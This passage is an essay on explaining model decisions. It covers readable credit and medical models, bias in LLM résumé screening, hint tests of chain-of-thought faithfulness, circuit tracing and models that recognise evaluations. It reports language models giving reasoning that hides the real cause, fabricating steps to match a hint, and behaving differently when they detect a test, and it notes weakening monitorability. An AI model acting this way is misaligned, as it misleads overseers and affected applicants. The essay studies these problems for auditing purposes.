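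*XNNTab* (2025) compared readable models with black boxes on seven data sets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases. The better of a decision tree and logistic regression came within 0.02 of the best black box on two data sets but fell 0.19 short on another. The paper's own method, a network designed so that people can read its internal concepts, came within 0.02 on six. Pretraining can also help readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a pretrained network that outputs the curves of an additive model.

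Rudin would object that benchmarks like these keep the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Readable models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Her objection is plausible, and the pneumonia model gives an example. Its strange curve for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded every normal rate as 0.

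### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models that come close to the best accuracy on a given dataset. The name comes from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and wants to approve those who are more likely than not to repay. For 300 of them the decision is close, because their chance of repaying is either 48% or 52%. A model that decides all 300 the wrong way is right for 48% of them instead of 52%, a difference of 12 people, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy across all applicants. If the 300 fall into 20 kinds of applicant, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to decide them, and all are within 1.2 points of the best. A simple model can therefore come that close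 to the best accuracy if it gets the 700 clear cases right.

Simple models also carry less risk of fitting accidents in the data. Rudin and Carlson give a standard bound for an algorithm that picks one model from a set of |F| candidates, using n past cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on past cases + √[ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points for a million candidates and 18.7 points for 2<sup>1000</sup>. But these are only upper limits, and large networks often do far better than they suggest.

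The Rashomon argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs support. If there are few close calls, the Rashomon set may be small, and even the clear cases may need a complicated rule. In Marx and colleagues' example, no purely additive model got more than 75 of the 100 people right.

The benchmark results fit the theory only partly. Loan defaults are hard to predict, and simple models do well on them. Airline satisfaction can be predicted almost perfectly, and there the EBM's AUC falls almost three times as far short of 1 as the best model's. But the EBM does worst on drivers' use of coupons, which is also hard to predict.

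A large Rashomon set also leads to predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to read. A refused applicant may not agree, but the institution can at least explain that it chose the simplest of the accurate models.

### Images, long models and opaque inputs

Rules and curves need features that mean something, and a single pixel doesn't. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One such network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These similarities determine the output, so the explanation is not post-hoc. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. However, learned layers that nobody can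 read determine what counts as similar. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two throats but not whether it used colour, texture or lighting. Text poses a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

An additive model can also be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees (both had an AUC of 0.783), but it had 4,456 terms, each with its own graph, which is too many for anyone to study. They suggest showing each patient's largest terms instead. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top six terms concerned frequent hospital stays and two drugs, and together added 1.49 to the model's total. Going from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.95, so the six numbers are correct but account for less than a third of that increase.

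Rudin has a better answer for models made of rules. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of late accounts". An applicant who meets that condition doesn't need to see the others, because it is enough for a refusal regardless of the rest of her file, though an auditor would still have to read all the conditions.

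A readable model can also have inputs that nobody can explain. The pneumonia model used findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. If a neural network read the X-rays, the model's terms would still add up exactly, but nobody could say why a patient was marked as having a collapsed lung. Likewise, a lender can tell an applicant how many points its model took off for her credit agency score without knowing how the agency calculated that score. Rudin's argument has to apply to every model in the chain, and the lender may control only the last one.

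### Secrecy and discrimination

Companies make money from secrecy, and Rudin admits that she sees no way around this obstacle except through policy. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell a formula that fits on a card. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when the applicant becomes more creditworthy. That holds when applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, but models also use features that predict repayment without causing it. If applicants learned that having 100 marks in a savings account would get them a loan, many would deposit the money without becoming any more likely to repay.

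She proposes a ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The 2026 ratings show that if "equally well" allows no margin, a company could almost always find a pretrained network that does slightly better, and the ban would rarely apply. Regulators would have to say how much accuracy they would give up. Her weaker proposal avoids this problem by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank's customers could then at least see whether they were getting an unreadable model for a gain of 0.002 in AUC.

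A readable model can still discriminate. Amsterdam's model was biased, and the first rule in the CORELS list flags 19-year-old men with no criminal record but not 19-year-old women with no record. Anyone can see that rule and object to it. The third rule uses prior offences, which are correlated with race in these data, although the rule looks neutral. Chouldechova's proof about error rates applies to rule lists as well as to COMPAS.

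If the lender that used postcodes had an additive model, its staff would still have to count refusals in each group to find the gap, but they could then delete the postcode term and count again.

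## Explaining large language models that inform decisions

The owner of an additive model that relies on postcodes can delete the postcode term, but an employer that screens applicants with a large language model has no such term to delete. A large language model is a neural network that is trained on vast amounts of text and outputs text. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one, and the model runs again with that token added. If the employer supplies a résumé and a job advert and asks for "yes" or "no", the decision is the next token.

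These models are far larger than any credit-scoring formula. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) compared models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Size alone changes little, though, because a network with a million weights was already unreadable.

The difference in inputs matters more. The lender's model had two features, and a reviewer could ask about each. A résumé has no fixed list of features. A name, a college, a hobby or a turn of phrase can each act as a proxy, and removing them all would remove most of the résumé.

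A language model can also write out reasons for its answer. SHAP and LIME compute an explanation from the model's outputs on other cases, but a language model generates its reasons the same way it generated the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that they describe the computation behind the answer. Readers may not think to check these reasons because, unlike a technical-looking table of SHAP values, they read like a fluent paragraph a hiring manager would write.

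Employers already use such systems on a large scale. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Banks also use language models, although US regulators' current guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

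### Bias that simple tests missed

Researchers usually test for hiring bias with pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with real employers. In early tests of this kind on language models, a short instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this would still be true in a more realistic hiring setting. They used information technology résumés and kept the anti-bias instructions in every condition, then added details an employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

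| What the model received | Gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Résumé and instructions only | about 2 points or less in four open models |
| The same, with details about Meta | up to 11 points in the open models; 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Details about Meta, with written reasoning before the answer | no measurable gap in the three commercial models |
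| The same, with an instruction to accept only the top 10% | the gap returned |

These figures are averages over four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gap, but when they deleted it the gap stayed about the same size. Removing names didn't solve the problem either. When they added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, using two historically Black colleges and two mainly White ones of similar standing, the models favoured candidates from the Black colleges.

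The last two rows of the table worry me most. An employer that had tested its system with written reasoning would have found no bias, and could then have reintroduced the bias by adding one ordinary sentence about being selective.

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a much larger audit in 2026, with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of profiles for each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. Every model released since 2024 had either no significant gap or one of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names. A field experiment with 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White-sounding names. Most of the newer models were therefore no more biased on average than human recruiters, though in the opposite direction.

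An average gap can hide how often a name decides the outcome. The model with the 3-point gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of these favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average, and an auditor who reported only the 3-point gap would have missed them.

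The audit was also similar to the simple audits that had misled earlier researchers. The models saw the company's name and the job title but no description of the company's culture, and Gao, Jiang and Yan turned off written reasoning and allowed only one-word answers. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender under those conditions. That is encouraging, but the model may behave differently when given an employer's own instructions.

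Even the direction of the bias can depend on the wording. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded language about "cultural fit" led them to penalise the same candidates. An employer can therefore change who gets an interview by rewriting the advert, without altering the model.

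### The hint test

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length because it improves the answers. A chain of thought also looks like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimates that 21.7% rely on them as a true account of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

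Researchers can check such reasoning without seeing inside the model:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Suppose a lender adds a note to 100 loan files saying that a colleague expects a refusal, and 40 decisions change from approval to refusal. If the reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those 40, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 files don't count because the note didn't change those decisions.

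Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter, then asked a new question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen.

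Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tested two models that had such training, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so readers can't assume that a longer explanation is more faithful.

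Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training predicted the rate better than its size did. For hints based on the user's apparent opinion, the average rate was only 53.9%.

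These rates are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, classification alone can't explain a range from 40% to 90%, which suggests that training can make stated reasoning much more faithful.

Another of Young's figures may matter more to an applicant. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. The gap could also arise because final answers are short, or because long texts often contain a keyword without crediting the hint. Either way, an employer that forwards only the final answer gives the applicant the less informative text.

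More recent work suggests that no single rate describes a model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models and found that what their reasoning mentions depends on how directly the cue states a preference and whether it appears in the user's message or in material the model fetched with a tool. When a screening system looks up an applicant's file, any cue in that file reaches the model through a tool.

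### When silence is a fault

Reasoning that leaves out a hint is not always false. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider its answer and find a sound argument for a new one. The argument would then accurately describe much of the computation, even though it omits the hint that prompted it.

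*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. An incomplete explanation is often harmless, but it is useless if it omits the only thing the reader asked about.

In the hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the name signalled a different race or gender. They found no instance in which the model's reasoning mentioned race or gender. The reasoning may have listed real strengths and weaknesses, but both versions of each résumé had the same ones, so they could not explain why only one got an interview.

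Résumé screening may be close to the worst case for relying on a model's stated reasoning. As *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes, several studies have found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. Many models, like most people, can't multiply two long numbers without writing down the steps, so the written steps probably produced the result. But a model can decide on a résumé without writing anything, as the one-word audit showed, so any reasoning it does write may contribute little to the decision. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the rest of the text follows them. It finds that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task.

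So the reasoning may be most trustworthy for hard technical problems and least trustworthy for judgements about people, which are the ones that laws on explanation are meant to cover. This is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from exam questions and puzzles.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers do help people predict what the models will do in other cases. That is a sensible standard, since an applicant wants to know what would happen if her circumstances changed. But in one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 and gave the person's occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. An explanation method can therefore be useful on average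 and still fail to reveal possible discrimination.

An employer can find such cases without relying on the model's reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for concepts whose presence changes a model's decisions and then discards those that the reasoning mentions, leaving influences that nobody could have found by reading it. The paper applied the procedure to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications. The procedure partly solves an old problem with comparing outcomes, which is that the auditor has to think of the right groups first.

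Under the judgment in CK's case, a company has to explain the principles it actually applied. If a language model makes the decision and also writes the letter explaining it, the letter alone is poor evidence of what those principles were. The employer should at least change the fact cited in the letter, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

### Splitting activations into concepts

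The other way to explain a model's output is to examine the computation itself, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. When a language model processes a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the network's layers update in turn. Some layers process each token separately, and attention layers move information from one token to another. Because the network represents more concepts than it has units (superposition) and spreads concepts over many units, examining the units one at a time reveals little.

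The spreading can sometimes be undone. In the earlier example with two units, someone who knew the directions for a steady income, (1, 1), and a long history, (1, −1), could split the values of an applicant with both:

(2, 0) = 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

In a real model nobody knows the directions, so researchers train a second network to find them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic does this. The second network reads the activations and tries to reproduce the outputs of the layers that process tokens separately. It has a very large number of units, 30 million for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and training minimises

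squared error of the reproduction + λ × penalty for active units

The penalty means that only around a hundred units are active for each token. A unit that is seldom active tends to stand for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the opening of a quotation. The researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. (They call these units features, but here they are "concept units".)

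Putting the second network in place of the original layers gives a replacement model. To explain one output, the researchers then

1. run the original and the replacement on the same prompt;
2. add an error term wherever the two differ, so that the outputs match exactly;
3. keep the attention patterns of the original fixed;
4. compute how much each active unit contributes to each later one, as its activity times the weight between them;
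5. delete the units and links that matter least to the output;
6. suppress or swap the remaining concepts in the original model, to check that the output changes as predicted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit for "say Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas unit, 0.5 from a unit for "say a capital", 0.2 directly from Dallas and 0.4 from an error term. The total is 2.3, and the 17% that comes from the error term is unexplained.

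*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a real case like this. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas concepts in the original model and activated those for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers could not have changed the original model's answer this way if the path through Texas had existed only in the replacement model.

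The method can also reveal false reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't compute this cosine. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the answer, and a misleading hint did not change the result.

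A milder case involves a model adding 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model partly used something like a lookup table, with a unit for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one.

### How much the replacement misses

After Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, their largest replacement for a small test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the rest. Adding error terms makes the outputs match on any given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms. In one representative graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through concept units, and the rest passed through error terms.

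Deleting units to make a graph readable costs more. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt about an acronym, where completeness is roughly the share of the important inputs that the graph accounts for:

| Units kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could study 27 units in an afternoon, but they leave out two-fifths of the story.

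A bigger gap is that the method records what information attention moved between tokens but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because attention had picked out option B, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A hiring decision probably depends heavily on which lines of the résumé attention picks out, so a graph of that decision could easily fail to show why those lines were picked.

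Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Those examples were also usually short prompts with a clear right answer, whereas a prompt to assess a résumé is longer and has no clear right answer.

### Networks with most of their weights removed

OpenAI has tried a different approach, training a network to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all the weights to be zero during training, leaving as few as one in 1,000 nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units. The parts of the network needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network of similar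 ability.

In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers found the whole mechanism, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it is, and attention copies this information to the end of the text.

Another mechanism determined how many brackets to close by averaging over the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary networks of similar ability. An explanation that helps people predict unseen faults is much more useful than one that is only plausible.

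Gao and colleagues write that weight-sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have had early results with "bridges" that translate between a sparse network and an ordinary one, so that the sparse network could help explain the ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks can be explained one by one, but that the same was not true of ordinary networks, which are the kind employers use.

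### Whether looking inside avoids the need to simplify

For the quotation marks, the 12 nodes are very nearly the whole mechanism, because deleting everything else leaves the network's performance on the task intact. But the task and the network are both tiny, rather like the lender's four-row table.

For a large model, the simplification happens at different steps. The replacement model approximates the original, the pruned graph omits most of the replacement model, and a label such as "Texas" only roughly summarizes when a unit is active. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse. A loan applicant who reads "the model associated your employer with instability" is therefore reading an explanation that has been simplified three times.

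Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies here too, since a replacement model can match the original's output while computing it differently. But researchers can test for this by intervening in the original, and can report how much of the influence passes through error terms. Neither LIME nor a written chain of thought comes with comparable checks. I think this makes the method an improvement for auditors, who can spend days on a graph and read the error figures. It helps the applicant much less, because they still need an explanation of one or two sentences and have to trust whoever wrote it.

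Looking inside can also be useful without explaining anything. Karvonen and Marks fed their open models texts associated with different races and genders and took the difference between the average activations as a direction. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. If the averages for two groups are 1 and 3, for example, a résumé at 2.7 moves to 2, and its other numbers stay as they were. In symbols, with v the activations, u the direction (of length 1) and b the midpoint:

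new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

The correction reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, although the researchers had found the direction from other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The correction worked without anyone learning why the models had favoured Black candidates. But it works only for traits that somebody has thought to look for, and it requires access to the model's activations. An employer that rents a commercial model normally lacks this access, so it would have to ask the developer.

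### Models that recognise a test

If explanations are this incomplete, an employer has more reason to test what its model does. A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way during the test as in use. A credit-scoring formula always meets this condition. A language model, however, can detect signs in its input that it may be undergoing a test, and those signs can affect its output as any other part of the input can.

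According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report found that the company's models had in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company added that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. Researchers who look for this recognition in a model's written reasoning will miss whatever the reasoning leaves out, which could be a lot, according to the hint tests.

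Monitoring models in use may not make up for this. Developers often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

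Nobody seems to have measured how often models recognise a hiring audit. Anthropic's warning concerns safety tests, which may be easier to recognise than a set of résumés. But two résumés that differ only in names from a well-known list, accompanied by a stern warning about discrimination, look very much like a test of bias. This might partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found so little bias until they added realistic detail, though they did not examine this possibility, and the detail may have affected the models' decisions in other ways.

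An employer can make a test much harder for a model to recognise by using its own material. It can take a random sample of real applications, change the name or the college on a copy of each, and send the copies through the live system one at a time, with the usual instructions and mixed in with other applications. The employer should also count interviews by group among its actual applicants, since those results don't come from a test.
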